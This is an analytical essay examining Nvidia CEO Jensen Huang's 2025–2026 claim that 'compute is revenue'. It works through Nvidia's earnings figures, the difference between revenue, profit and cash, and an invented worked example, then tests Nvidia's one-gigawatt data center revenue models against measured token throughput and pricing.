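# Jensen Huang's claim that "compute is revenue" and the economics of AI data centers

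## What Huang said in August 2026, and what the terms mean

On August 26, 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said that artificial intelligence (AI) had reached its inflection point and was doing useful work. "Its tokens are productive and profitable. Now, compute is revenue." His statement was published with Nvidia's results for the quarter ended July 26 (NVIDIA, 2026). Compute here means the chips, networking and power used to train and run AI models. Huang meant that an AI data center is like a factory whose output sells at a profit, so a customer who installs more chips earns more. He had already equated compute with revenue on an earnings call in February (Gerut, 2026). Nvidia sells the chips and gains if customers believe him. Gizmodo's *‘Compute Equals Revenues’* raised this objection at the time, with a headline that said Nvidia needs the catchphrase to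 be true.

### Nvidia and what it sells

Huang founded Nvidia in 1993. According to the World Economic Forum's short biography *Jensen Huang*, the company started in graphics for personal computers and invented the graphics processing unit, or GPU, in 1999. A GPU performs many simple calculations at the same time. Games need this to draw moving images, and the neural networks behind modern AI turned out to need it too.

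Nvidia's revenue that quarter was $96.2 billion, of which $89.0 billion came from data-center products and only a small part from games. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, split the data-center figure in two on a call with analysts the same afternoon, transcribed in NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). About $49 billion came from hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft. The other $40 billion came from all other customers, including neoclouds, newer and smaller companies that mainly rent out GPUs. Nvidia sells these customers whole systems of processors, networking and software, and calls a data center built this way an AI factory. Kress said Nvidia does not own a cloud itself, so when Huang talks about profitable tokens, he is referring to other companies' sales.

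A token is a small unit of text, code or other data, often a word or part of one. AI models read and produce tokens, and sellers usually charge by the token. Before a model can produce tokens worth buying, a developer has to train it, which means adjusting its internal numbers using huge amounts of data. Running the finished model for users is called inference. A lab, meaning a company that builds models, earns money from users only through inference, so those sales must later cover the cost of the compute used for training. Gayton (2026), in *Nvidia links AI factory economics to inference and efficiency*, described the economics of AI factories as depending more and more on inference revenue. A cloud company that rents GPUs to a lab for training, however, collects rent whether or not the resulting model ever sells.

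The industry measures large data centers by the electric power they can draw, because power limits how many chips a site can run. A gigawatt is one billion watts, and a site of that size costs tens of billions of dollars. Spending on assets that last for years is called capital expenditure. Accountants subtract it from profit gradually over the asset's expected life, rather than all in the year of purchase, and the yearly charge is called depreciation.

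### Revenue, profit and cash

Huang's claim is about revenue, which is easy to mistake for profit. Revenue is the value of what a company delivered to customers in a period, whether or not they have paid. Profit is revenue minus the costs that belong to the same period. Cash flow is the money that came in during the period minus the money that went out.

Nvidia's accounts for the quarter show how much revenue, profit and cash can differ, even in a healthy business. Revenue was $96.2 billion and net profit was $59.7 billion, including $7.8 billion in pre-tax gains on shares in other companies. Operations brought in only $24.1 billion of cash, and $21.3 billion remained after Nvidia bought equipment and similar assets. The largest reason cash was lower than profit was that customers' unpaid bills grew by $22.3 billion. Kress explained that Nvidia had given certain large buyers with good credit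 longer to pay. Nvidia also put $5.8 billion more into inventory as it prepared to launch Vera Rubin, its newest system. None of this is a sign of trouble by itself, since operations had produced $50.3 billion the quarter before. But cash from operations fell by more than half while revenue rose.

### Following one payment

An invented example helps to show whose revenue the slogan is about. Suppose that businesses pay an AI lab $100 million a year for tokens. The lab rents its computing from a cloud company for $70 million a year and spends $20 million on staff and everything else. To serve the lab, the cloud company has bought $200 million of Nvidia equipment, which it expects to use for five years, and it spends $20 million a year on electricity, buildings and other running costs. The only real number in the example is Nvidia's gross margin of 75%, the share of a sale left after the cost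 of making the product. The first year then looks like this:

| Company (invented figures, $ million) | Revenue | Costs charged to the year | Profit | Cash in minus cash out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | 100 | 70 rent, 20 staff and other | 10 | +10 |
| Cloud company | 70 | 40 depreciation, 20 running costs | 10 | −150 |
| Nvidia | 200 | 50 cost of making the equipment | 150, before research, overheads and tax | +150, on the same basis |

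The three companies report a total of $370 million in revenue, while the users paid $100 million. The total counts most of the users' money twice, first when the lab receives it and again when the lab passes it on as rent. It also includes a sale of equipment that the rent will take years to cover. So adding the AI revenues of labs, clouds and chip makers does not give the size of the AI market.

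The timing matters as much as the double counting. Nvidia gets its $200 million in revenue at the start, however long the lab keeps renting. The cloud company reports a profit in the first year even though it has spent $150 million more than it has collected. It had to borrow that money or take it from another of its businesses. If the lab rents for five years, the cloud company collects $350 million, spends $300 million and comes out $50 million ahead. If the lab leaves after two years and no other customer replaces it, the cloud company has collected $140 million and spent $240 million.

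The cloud company's revenue also doesn't prove that users paid. Suppose users spend only $50 million a year with the lab, and investors put in another $40 million. The lab can still cover its rent and staff, so the cloud company and Nvidia report the same figures as in the table. Something like this happens on a large scale. Kress told analysts that venture capital funding in AI exceeded $400 billion in the first half of 2026 and that roughly 70% of such funding goes to compute. Nvidia is one of the investors, with nearly $50 billion in frontier AI labs. Critics call it circular financing when a supplier funds customers who then buy its products. Kress raised the term herself and rejected it, arguing that usage of the labs' products is soaring and that Nvidia could redeploy the equipment to other customers.

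For the businesses at the end of the chain, which buy the tokens, compute is an expense. It becomes revenue only if they sell more because of it or cut other costs. Compute is an expense for Nvidia too. Its operating expenses rose 10% from one quarter to the next, which Kress attributed mainly to computing infrastructure costs and pay.

### Huang's argument

The results release gives the slogan with little reasoning. Huang explained it near the end of the call, when Ben Reitzes, an analyst at Melius Research, asked how demand would change if AI could improve itself or match human abilities in general. Huang expected demand to climb further, but he called such milestones "kind of senseless at this point". He thought it mattered more that AI now does productive and useful work, and that it generates profitable tokens, meaning tokens that sell for more than they cost to make. His third point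 was that "if we had more compute, we could generate more profitable tokens", which brings more profit to the services that sell them.

As evidence that AI is useful, Huang pointed mainly to agents, programs in which a model plans a task, uses software tools and works through many steps with little supervision. He estimated that an agent needs 15 to 100 times as much compute as a person using a model directly, depending on the problem, and he believed that agents had overtaken people as the main users of AI within the previous month. Nvidia has about 40,000 employees, and he imagined it with 400,000 or 4 million agents, all running continuously. This explains well why customers would consume more tokens, but it is weaker evidence of what the work is worth to them. An agent that uses 50 times the compute also costs far more to run, so its results have to be worth correspondingly more to the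 buyer.

Whether tokens are profitable depends on which costs are counted. Huang said that the frontier labs' margins are "fantastic" and that clouds find renting out GPUs "insanely profitable". A lab can earn a good margin on each token after paying for the electricity and chips that produced it, and still lose money once training, research and salaries are included. On the same call, Kress said that the labs are growing faster than their balance sheets and credit can support, which is why Nvidia helps to finance them. The labs may still have high margins on tokens, but those margins do not yet cover the cost of their growth.

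Huang then concludes that more compute means more profit, which assumes that compute is scarce. His list leaves out this premise, though he and Kress defended it at length elsewhere on the call. Even if every token sold today earns a profit, additional tokens may not, because they need buyers at something like today's price. If buyers are already waiting, a new data center serves them and earns what the existing ones earn. Otherwise, its owner has to cut prices, draw customers away from other data centers or leave chips idle.

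### How scarce compute is

Nvidia's evidence for scarcity was its forecast that revenue would grow by about 70% in fiscal 2028, which is roughly calendar 2027. Huang noted that the company had never before given guidance a year ahead. Gerut (2026), in *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*, calculated that this implied revenue of $690 billion to $700 billion, compared with the roughly $570 billion analysts had expected. Kress called the outlook "supply-constrained" and said that customers' forecasts pointed to "our growth doubling next year", a loose phrase that analysts on the call took to mean growth of 100%. Huang did not correct them, and said that demand was "much greater than 70%". On Gerut's figures, the difference between 70% and 100% growth is about $120 billion of products that customers would like to buy that year but Nvidia cannot supply.

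Kress added that customers were fully using Nvidia's hardware in every cloud it serves, and that she expected supply to remain a bottleneck through at least the end of fiscal 2028. Huang declined to rank the shortages and said the entire supply chain was running at full capacity. On December 1, after Huang had resigned and returned within two weeks, EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026) reported that Kress now expected fiscal 2028 revenue to grow about 75%, from a higher base, with demand still above supply.

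This is decent evidence that buyers want more chips than they can get. Sales on that scale are hard to fake, and Nvidia didn't need to set a target that would be embarrassing to miss. But there are several reasons not to read it as proof that users want more tokens than they can get, which the argument requires.

The customer forecasts that Nvidia reports are plans, and buyers who expect a shortage have a motive to ask for more than they need. Some of the demand also depends on Nvidia's own money. Kress expected roughly a quarter of Nvidia's business in the coming year to come from labs for which it will use its balance sheet. Revenue can also grow through higher prices, without an equal increase in computing capacity. Bill Birmingham of the investment firm Rex Financial, whose note Gerut quoted, put Nvidia's recent price increases at about 15%, as the company passed on the rising cost of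 memory chips. When Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein asked how much of the forecast growth came from pricing, Huang talked about new customers and more expensive systems but did not say what share came from price. A bottleneck through fiscal 2028 also covers only the early part of the equipment's life, and buyers will need to keep it busy well after that.

### Three things the slogan can mean

People who quote "compute is revenue" may be making quite different claims, and they often treat evidence for one claim as evidence for another.

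The most modest reading of Huang's claim is that there is no revenue without compute, since a lab cannot sell tokens it has no chips to produce. This is close to a truism, and it gives no reason to buy more chips. Kress made a stronger claim about the frontier labs, that compute limits their growth, rather than their technology or customer demand. This could well be right for a lab that is turning customers away, and one could check it by seeing whether sales jump when new capacity arrives.

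On the call, Huang usually made a stronger claim, that every added unit of compute finds a paying buyer. When hyperscalers switch on Nvidia systems, he said, "their revenues go up", and compute "directly translates into increased revenues". Two ways to check this are utilization, which is the share of installed capacity doing paid work, and the prices of GPUs and tokens. Today's full utilization supports him, but the quantity of tokens for sale grows much faster than the number of data centers. Nvidia advertises that Vera Rubin produces 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as its predecessor, Grace Blackwell Ultra, at one thirty-fifth of the cost per token. If users do not want 30 times as many tokens from the same site, the price has to drop. Huang would presumably answer that the agents will use them, since he puts their demand for compute in the same range. One year of shortage doesn't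 show whether the agents' work will bring in enough money to pay for that many tokens.

An investor cares most about a third claim, that the investment earns back its cost. Full utilization does not guarantee this. In the invented example, the cloud company rented out all of its equipment for two years and still ended up $100 million short. Huang made a very strong version of the claim in the last minutes of the call, when he said he had "heard the other day" that data centers costing $50 billion now return their investment in less than a year. He did not say who told him or which customer had done it. Such a site would need to have more than $50 billion left within twelve months after paying for electricity, staff and other running costs. The cloud company in the example makes a profit every year and needs four years to recover the cost of its equipment.

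The answer can also differ between links in the chain. A cloud company with a solid contract may recover its money from a lab that is losing its investors' money, and the lab may prosper by selling to businesses that get little for what they spend. Outside analysts were most doubtful about those businesses. Birmingham thought it dangerous for Nvidia to raise prices while customers' return on AI was "still unknown". Naveen Chhabra of the research firm Forrester agreed with Huang that demand was accelerating, but in ITPro's *‘Now, compute is revenue’* he advised companies that use AI to worry less about acquiring GPUs and more about getting "measurable business value" out of what they had bought.

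## How the claim developed from 2025 to November 2026

Huang's slogan developed from an older argument that a data center owner who cannot get more electricity for a site can still raise its output by producing more tokens per watt. Nvidia promotes its new chips partly by promising that improvement. Huang was already calling data centers "AI factories" in March 2022, when Nvidia announced its Hopper chips, and by summer 2025 the company's executives were using the term on calls with analysts without explaining it.

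### August 2025: efficiency as revenue

Kress and Huang set out this argument on August 27, 2025, a year before the slogan appeared in a results release. In NVIDIA's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Kress said the newest systems were expected to produce ten times as many tokens per watt as Hopper, "which translates to revenues as data centers are power limited". Huang agreed that performance per watt "drives directly to revenues", and repeated his saying to analysts, "the more you buy, the more you grow".

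The reasoning fits in one line:

revenue = power × tokens per unit of energy × share of tokens sold × price per token

Better chips raise the second term. If an owner replaces Hopper with systems that are ten times as efficient, and the share sold and the price stay the same, revenue rises tenfold. Huang was answering a question about customers who design their own chips, and his argument is a sound reason to fill a data center with efficient chips rather than inefficient ones. It is a weaker reason to build the data center, because that decision also depends on demand, prices and costs. Huang also promised "extremely great margins" but gave no figures.

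Kress said that $3 million of Nvidia equipment could generate $30 million in token revenue, and called this a tenfold return. Tenfold is the ratio of revenue to the purchase price. She did not say how many years the revenue would take to arrive, what price per token she had assumed, or how much the owner would spend on power, buildings and staff, all of which a buyer would need to know to calculate a return.

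By November 2025 investors were asking about an AI bubble. Huang told them that from Nvidia's vantage point "we see something very different" (Gerut, 2026, *What AI bubble?*). He described three shifts in computing: from ordinary processors to GPUs, from older machine learning to generative AI, and from generative AI to agents. Cost savings and revenue growth had fully funded the first two, he said, while agents were a new layer that would need investment. He was presenting agents mainly as something to pay for, but three months later he used them as his main evidence that the spending paid off.

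### February 2026: "compute equals revenues"

The doubts had grown by the time Nvidia reported its next results, on February 25, 2026. Buntz (2026) wrote in *NVIDIA's $68B quarter puts token economics at the center of R&D computing* that most investors now ranked an AI bubble as the year's top financial risk. Michael Burry, known for betting against the American housing market before 2008, was betting against Nvidia and comparing it to Cisco, the networking company at the center of the dot-com collapse.

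In NVIDIA's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Bank of America analyst Vivek Arya noted that the top cloud customers' capital expenditure was close to $700 billion for the year, that many investors doubted it could grow again the next year, and that several of these companies were generating less cash. He asked how confident Huang was that they could keep increasing their spending, and whether Nvidia could still grow if they could not.

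Huang replied, "I am confident in their cash flow growing." He said agents had become useful to businesses everywhere, so demand for compute had soared. He argued that a cloud company without compute cannot generate tokens, and without tokens it cannot grow its revenue, so "compute equals revenues".

Huang's reasoning was about revenue, but Arya had asked about cash. A cloud company whose yearly revenue rises by $50 billion while its capital expenditure rises by $100 billion has grown but has less cash than before. Huang also did not answer the second half of the question. The two steps of his argument show only that compute is necessary for revenue, which nobody on the call had disputed.

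To go further and say that compute "equals" revenue, he needed evidence of unmet demand, and he offered some later in the call. He said Anthropic was "severely capacity constrained" and even six-year-old GPUs in the cloud were fully rented at rising prices. The old GPUs are good evidence because computers normally rent for less as they age. He gave his most careful version of the claim in reply to the last question, from Jim Schneider of Goldman Sachs. He argued that if new software needs tokens, and if companies can charge for those tokens, then building data centers drives revenue. That version is hard to fault, but skeptics doubted that companies could charge for the tokens.

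Huang also used the phrase to urge customers to buy from Nvidia, not only to justify the spending to investors. When another analyst asked about Nvidia's software, he argued that since every site has a power limit, a cloud company's revenue depends on choosing the architecture with the best performance per watt, by which he meant Nvidia's.

### Gizmodo's objection

Gizmodo objected that Nvidia needs the phrase to be true. It cited Evercore analysts, who had warned that capital expenditure could turn cash flow negative at the hyperscalers, which are Nvidia's customers. It also cited a Goldman Sachs analyst who had put AI's contribution to US economic growth in 2025 at "basically zero", and a recent survey in which 70% of firms used AI but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity. Finally, it cited Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, who had said a week earlier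 that his company had not really seen AI penetrate the way large businesses operate.

Evercore's warning bears directly on Arya's question, which Huang's answer did little to address. The survey concerns the companies at the end of the chain, which can spend heavily on tokens for a year or two before they see any gain in productivity. The labs and clouds still collect revenue during that time, so the survey does not refute "compute equals revenues" for a cloud company, though it gives a reason to doubt how long the revenue will last. Lightcap's remark is perhaps the most persuasive of the four points, since he had strong commercial reasons to say the opposite.

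But much of this evidence described 2025, while Huang's case rested on agents that had spread in the previous few months. Gizmodo acknowledged that some experts expected Anthropic's Claude Cowork, a new agent for office work, to be a turning point. Nvidia's shares rose that evening after the results, then lost most of the gain after the call.

### March and May 2026: more companies, and profit

In March Huang made the argument to a wider audience at a Morgan Stanley technology conference. According to Morgan Stanley's *Compute Is the New Economy* (2026), he called tokens per watt "the single most important thing for the top line of companies", or their revenue. He argued that chief executives have to choose their equipment very carefully because each data center has a fixed power supply. In a keynote that month he also estimated how much a one-gigawatt site could earn.

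Huang repeated his efficiency argument from the previous August but now applied the slogan to far more companies. "Every single company will need compute for revenues," he said, because compute becomes intelligence, intelligence becomes a digital workforce, and the workforce brings in revenue. He was also certain that "compute equals GDP". But most companies buy tokens rather than sell them, and the digital workforce they pay for still has to make something customers want. Huang offered no figures for that last step, which Gizmodo's survey cast doubt on.

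He also said that agents can consume a million times as many tokens as a standard prompt. In August 2025 he had suggested that an agent that reasons might need 100 or 1,000 times the computation of a one-shot answer, or possibly more. By August 2026 his estimate was 15 to 100 times the compute of a person using a model. These comparisons use different baselines, and the first counts tokens rather than computation, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. But they vary so widely that I would not base a forecast of demand on any of them.

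On May 20, Huang put more emphasis on profit. In NVIDIA's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Ben Reitzes of Melius Research asked whether hyperscalers would keep raising capital expenditure quickly after 2026. Huang said he expected them to because "compute is revenues, compute is profit". In his closing remarks he said, "Tokens are now profitable. So model makers are in a race to produce more."

Kress had given the best evidence for this. The rent on an H100, a GPU of the Hopper generation, had risen 20% since the start of the year, and cloud prices for the still older A100 were up nearly 15%. She said customers were earning profitable revenue from GPUs beyond their depreciable life, after they had written off the full cost. Such owners keep nearly all the revenue left after running costs.

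But this is evidence about companies that own GPUs, and Huang was talking about model makers, many of which rent them. Higher rents increase the cloud company's revenue and the lab's costs. The lab may still profit from its tokens if its customers pay enough, but rising rents cannot show that. Neither executive gave a profit margin for any lab.

Huang also seems to have been about a year ahead in his spending figures on that call. He told Reitzes that hyperscalers' capital expenditure was "at $1 trillion this year", but Kress had just said that analysts expected it to pass $1 trillion in 2027. In August she put the top five companies at nearly $800 billion for 2026 and $1.3 trillion for 2027. Those figures partly answer Arya's question from February, since the big clouds had kept raising their budgets, but they don't show whether cash flow had kept up.

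### What "now" added in August

Huang had been equating compute with revenue for six months when he said in August that "now, compute is revenue", but his reason had changed. In February he argued that a company needs compute before it can sell tokens. That is true even of a lab that loses money on every token, and such a lab would only lose more by adding chips. In August he began by saying that tokens are productive and profitable, so by his argument adding compute would also add profit.

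The change was more gradual than "now" suggests. In February, midway through his answer to Arya, Huang had already said that tokens were profitable for cloud providers. In May he said the same of model makers. By August he had put the claim at the top of Nvidia's results statement, without specifying whose tokens he meant, and on the call he spoke of more profit for "all of the services". He widened the group he described as profitable each time, but Nvidia published much less evidence for the later additions than for cloud providers.

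Huang also used the August statement to address the worry that the whole boom depended on one buyer. He said in NVIDIA's release that a year earlier "one lab alone was driving the buildout", but that there was now "a golden age of new AI labs".

Kress told analysts on the August call that "more compute drives more revenue", and pointed to the hyperscalers' latest results, in which revenue growth had accelerated and margins had widened as new GPUs came online, according to NVIDIA's transcript. This is better evidence than a general statement about tokens, because investors can check it against the companies' audited accounts. But hyperscalers also sell advertising, software and, in Amazon's case, groceries, so a wider margin for the whole company may have little to do with its newest GPUs. The cost of those GPUs also reduces reported profit only gradually, through depreciation.

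### November 2026: results without Huang

Huang resigned on November 12 (CBS News, 2026), and Kress became interim chief executive. She presented the next results on November 17. Quarterly revenue was $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year earlier, including $107.6 billion from data centers.

Investors had wondered whether Nvidia would withdraw its August forecast of 70% growth for fiscal 2028, which was well above the 44% that analysts had expected, according to Fortune (2026). *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Kress raised the forecast to 75% and told analysts that "it's business as usual at Nvidia". The revenue implied by the forecast rose by more than the five-point change suggests, because expected revenue for fiscal 2027 had risen too. Adding the three reported quarters to the $130 billion that Nvidia forecast for the fourth gives about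 $424 billion for fiscal 2027. Growth of 75% would then bring fiscal 2028 to roughly $740 billion, compared with the $690 billion to $700 billion implied in August.

Nvidia had also beaten its own quarterly forecast every time since August 2025, by between 5% and 7%:

| Quarter ended | Nvidia's forecast ($ billion) | Revenue ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 54 | 57.0 |
| January 2026 | about 65 | 68.1 |
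| April 2026 | 78 | 82 |
| July 2026 | 91 | 96.2 |
| October 2026 | 108 | 115.8 |
| January 2027 | 130 | not yet reported |

Kress did not repeat the slogan in her statement for Nvidia's release. She said "Our momentum is real" and praised the company's technology, people and plans for future chips. Wheatley noted that she kept largely to Nvidia's own numbers on the call. But Nvidia still cited its customers' order books. AlphaSense's *NVIDIA Corp Earnings*, a summary of the call, gives the cloud industry's backlog as $2.5 trillion, up from the more than $2 trillion that Kress cited in August. Backlog is revenue that customers have signed for but the clouds have not yet earned.

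Kress seems to have dropped the phrase but kept at least part of the argument behind it. I would not read much into the omission, because five days after the chief executive had left, investors mainly wanted to hear that Nvidia itself was sound, and she had made the argument in her own words three months before.

### Why Nvidia's sales are weak evidence of its customers' returns

Nvidia's November results show that customers spent twice as much as a year earlier, which suggests that they expected the chips to make them money. The results don't prove that Huang was right, because Nvidia reports a sale when it delivers the equipment, long before anyone knows whether the customer will earn the money back. If two cloud companies each buy $10 billion of equipment, Nvidia reports $20 billion of sales, even if one company earns its money back in three years and the other never does.

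An order is evidence of what the buyer expected. The best reply on Nvidia's behalf is that the hyperscalers are experienced buyers. They have run its earlier systems for years, can see in their own accounts what those systems earn, and keep buying more. That deserves some weight, and more than a survey of investor sentiment does.

The timing weakens Huang's argument, though. He said in August that customers often have to secure land, power and buildings two or three years ahead, which means many of today's purchases follow from decisions made before the agents he credits with the boom existed. There has also been almost no time to test the claim on the newest equipment. Nvidia sold nearly $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in their first quarter of production shipments, according to AlphaSense's summary, and the earliest had shipped only about three months before Kress reported the figure.

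Buyers also have reasons to order that do not depend on a good return. A cloud company that runs short of capacity may lose customers to a rival for years, so buying chips that will barely pay for themselves can make sense. Some labs can place orders because Nvidia backs them financially.

Finally, the slogan can increase Nvidia's sales. A board that believes compute is revenue will approve a larger order whether or not it is right, so Nvidia's sales cannot confirm the claim. Its customers' accounts are a better test because they show how much revenue new sites bring in after they open and how much remains after running costs, depreciation and interest.

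## What a one-gigawatt data center costs and can earn

Huang usually uses a one-gigawatt data center as his example. In March 2026 he presented a model of the revenue from such a site, and in August he and Kress said roughly what one costs to build. The March model leaves out costs, so working out whether the site makes money requires both sets of figures.

### The revenue formula

Written out in units, the formula behind Huang's efficiency argument is:

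yearly revenue = megawatts × tokens per second per megawatt × seconds in a year × utilization × price per token

A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, and a year has about 31.5 million seconds. The second term, throughput per megawatt, depends on the chips. Nvidia's newest rack of 72 GPUs is the Vera Rubin NVL72. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026), published by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tests AI hardware, puts the rack's output at 96,446 tokens per second per megawatt when each user receives 300 tokens a second. The cloud company CoreWeave measured this on a pre-production rack, and SemiAnalysis had not verified the result.

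At that rate, a gigawatt would produce about 3 quadrillion tokens a year. If the owner sold all of them at $5 per million, revenue would be $15.2 billion. At 60% utilization, it would be $9.1 billion. These figures count only output tokens, but sellers usually charge for input tokens too, and CoreWeave's test used eight input tokens for each output token. The price here must therefore include everything the seller collects per million output tokens, including charges for input.

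Huang repeated his point about fixed power in the March keynote, saying "A one gigawatt factory will never become two" (NVIDIA, *Transcript*, 2026). Utilization also can't exceed 100%, and competitors limit the price, so throughput per megawatt is the term the owner can raise a lot by choosing different chips. If power were plentiful, an owner could buy twice as many chips with half the efficiency and might make more profit if the chips were cheap enough.

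Nvidia also sells ways to use the power more fully. One fits up to 40% more GPUs within the same power limit, according to NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*. That raises output per megawatt, but the owner has to pay for the extra GPUs.

### Total output against speed for one user

The same chips can produce many slow tokens or fewer fast ones. To generate a token, a GPU has to read the model's parameters, the numbers set in training, from its memory. If the GPU serves a large group of users together, it can use each read for all of them, which raises total output but makes each user wait longer for the next token.

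In CoreWeave's measurements, raising the speed for each user from 300 to 350 tokens a second cut output from 96,446 to 70,703 tokens per second per megawatt. Each megawatt could then serve about 200 users at once instead of about 320, and the owner would have to charge 36% more per token to earn the same. Older systems reach their limit at lower speeds. In the tests that Ibarra and colleagues compared, GB200, the first Grace Blackwell rack, could not exceed 250 tokens a second per user, and GB300, the Grace Blackwell Ultra version, could not exceed 300.

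Few human readers need such speeds. Techzine's *Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU targets agentic AI inference at GTC 2026* notes that 100 tokens a second feels fast enough to a person but would be very slow for agents that continuously exchange messages. Nvidia is targeting up to 1,500 tokens a second for those agents. When an agent takes dozens of steps to finish a task, its user has to wait for all of them, so some buyers have a reason to pay more for speed. Nvidia's revenue model depends heavily on how much more they will pay.

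### The March 2026 model

Huang argued in the keynote that tokens will split into grades as the market matures, as other commodities have. He proposed a free tier and four prices, rising with the size of the model, the speed, and the amount of text the model can take into account, called its context. NVIDIA lists the model behind each tier on the product page for its Groq system:

| Tier | Price per million tokens | Model | Context (tokens) | Share of power |
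|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Qwen-3, 235 billion parameters | 32,000 | 25% |
| Medium | $3 | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion parameters | 128,000 | 25% |
| High | $6 | GPT-type, 2 trillion parameters | 128,000 | 25% |
| Premium | $45 | GPT-type, 2 trillion parameters | 400,000 | 25% |
| Ultra | $150 | GPT-type, 2 trillion parameters | 400,000 | none in the basic example |

The model allocates 250 megawatts to each of the first four tiers, multiplies each tier's throughput by its price, and adds up the results. According to *GTC 2026 recap* (Lockwood, 2026), Huang's slide put annual revenue at $30 billion for a gigawatt of Blackwell and $150 billion for a gigawatt of Vera Rubin. Huang said Blackwell also earned five times as much as the previous generation, which implies about $6 billion for Hopper.

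Much of the revenue would come from the premium tier. A megawatt serving the $45 tier can earn as much as one serving the $3 tier with one-fifteenth as many tokens. Huang said Vera Rubin increases throughput tenfold in the most valuable tier. RCR Wireless' *Agents, inference and token economics* identifies this as the $45 tier, at 400 tokens a second per user. He gave no single multiple for the other tiers. If their throughput only doubled, premium tokens would have to bring in about $112 billion of the $150 billion.

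CoreWeave's measurements do not yet support anything like that. CoreWeave measured 70,703 tokens per second per megawatt at 350 tokens a second. At that throughput and $45 per million tokens, 250 megawatts would earn about $25 billion a year, even if the owner sold every token. CoreWeave also used DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters, while Nvidia assumes a model with 2 trillion for the premium tier. Better software should narrow the gap, since Ibarra and colleagues expect Vera Rubin to keep improving as Blackwell did. But the slide's forecast will hold only if throughput rises several times over or the cheaper tiers earn far more than they seem likely to.

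Buyers also have to accept the prices. To defend the $150 tier, Huang imagined a researcher who uses 50 million tokens a day and said that for a research team the cost was "not even a thing". At $150 per million tokens, that researcher would spend $7,500 a day, or nearly $1.9 million over 250 working days. Later in the same keynote, Huang put an engineer's base pay at a few hundred thousand dollars a year. A team chasing a valuable drug or chip design might well pay several times a salary for tokens, but it seems unlikely that buyers would ordinarily pay that price for a large part of a site's output.

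Another pair of numbers in the keynote is inconsistent. Huang said that a one-gigawatt site would go from 2 million to 700 million tokens a second in two years, a 350-fold increase. But at 2 million tokens a second, a Hopper site would have to charge about $95 per million tokens, twice the premium price, to earn the $6 billion a year that the revenue model implies. He was probably quoting the gain at a speed Hopper can barely reach, where almost any newer chip looks far better.

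Huang called the revenue calculation a "simplistic example", and Nvidia labels the throughput and revenue on its product page as projections. Lockwood wrote in his notes on the conference that he was sure nobody would make $150 billion a year from a gigawatt of Vera Rubin. He objected that the model assumes 100% utilization and leaves out the cost of construction and electricity, and that new GPUs lose value quickly. He still thought that Nvidia had picked the right variables and that Vera Rubin is better value for a buyer than Blackwell.

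Lockwood also argued that it takes about a year to start earning from new chips. Microsoft first ran a GB200 rack in October 2024, and OpenAI released its first model trained partly on GB200 in December 2025. This argument is weaker than his others because a cloud company can charge rent while its customer is still training a model, and new chips can run existing models. Delay is still expensive, since the owner has already paid for the equipment.

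### What the Groq chips add

Nvidia addresses the trade-off between speed and volume with a second kind of chip. In December 2025, it licensed technology from Groq, which designs inference chips, and hired the team behind it. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils Vera Rubin Platform And Groq 3 Integration*, a Groq 3 chip has about one twenty-fifth of the computing power of a Rubin GPU, but it can read its memory at 150 terabytes a second, compared with 22 for the GPU. A chip needs to read memory quickly to serve a small number of users at high speed.

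The drawback of Groq's chips is their small memory, 500 megabytes per chip compared with 288 gigabytes on a Rubin GPU. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up 500 gigabytes, which would fit on two Rubin GPUs but needs about 1,000 Groq chips. Nvidia therefore combines the two. The Rubin GPUs process the user's input and hold the context. Both kinds of chip then work on each new token, with the Groq chips doing the part that depends most on reading parameters quickly.

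Huang advised owners whose customers mainly want volume to buy no Groq chips. For a site with a lot of coding and other valuable work, he suggested adding them to about a quarter of the data center. Counterpoint Research reports that Nvidia estimates the combination can raise yearly revenue to ten times Blackwell's. On the keynote's figures, that would be $300 billion per gigawatt. The additional $150 billion again depends on selling expensive tokens. CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU* reports that the 35-fold throughput gain Nvidia advertised for the combination is for a trillion-parameter model that gives each user 500 tokens a second. Nvidia assumed a price of $45 per million tokens for that model.

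By August Huang sounded more modest, telling analysts that throughput with Groq would be "a lot lower" and the cost per token higher, and that the vast majority of data centers would use only Vera Rubin NVL72. Nvidia had just announced a record of 3,400 tokens a second for the Groq system. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* points out that Nvidia measured this speed on a private endpoint before release, while its competitors' results came from services open to customers. The record was also set with a model of 31 billion parameters, a small fraction of the size assumed in the premium tier.

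### Where "30 times" comes from

In its post, Nvidia says that Vera Rubin without the Groq chips delivers up to 30 times the throughput of Grace Blackwell Ultra and cuts token cost by up to 35-fold. Nvidia measured this by running DeepSeek V4 Pro on recorded sessions of agents writing code, part of a SemiAnalysis test called AgentX. StorageReview gives the context length as 140,000 tokens and notes that the advantage grows as the speed for each user increases. SemiAnalysis had not finished reviewing the results when Nvidia published the post.

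Ibarra and colleagues found much smaller gains on DeepSeek R1 with short, single requests. Vera Rubin produced about twice as much per megawatt as Grace Blackwell Ultra did in July 2026 at speeds up to 100 tokens a second per user, and about four times as much around 200. At 300, it produced 5.4 times as much, but they attribute that to the older system barely working at that speed. CoreWeave advertised a tenfold gain from the same measurements by comparing them with GB200 results from 2025, when Blackwell's software was a year less developed.

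Both tests can be right. Because Vera Rubin has more and faster memory, Ibarra and colleagues expected it to do better on long coding sessions than CoreWeave's short test could show. But an owner who mainly serves ordinary chat should plan for a gain closer to two times than 30. Nvidia's multiples for the previous generation also varied. The company advertised up to 50 times Hopper's throughput per megawatt for Grace Blackwell Ultra on low-latency work, and later up to 15 times on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

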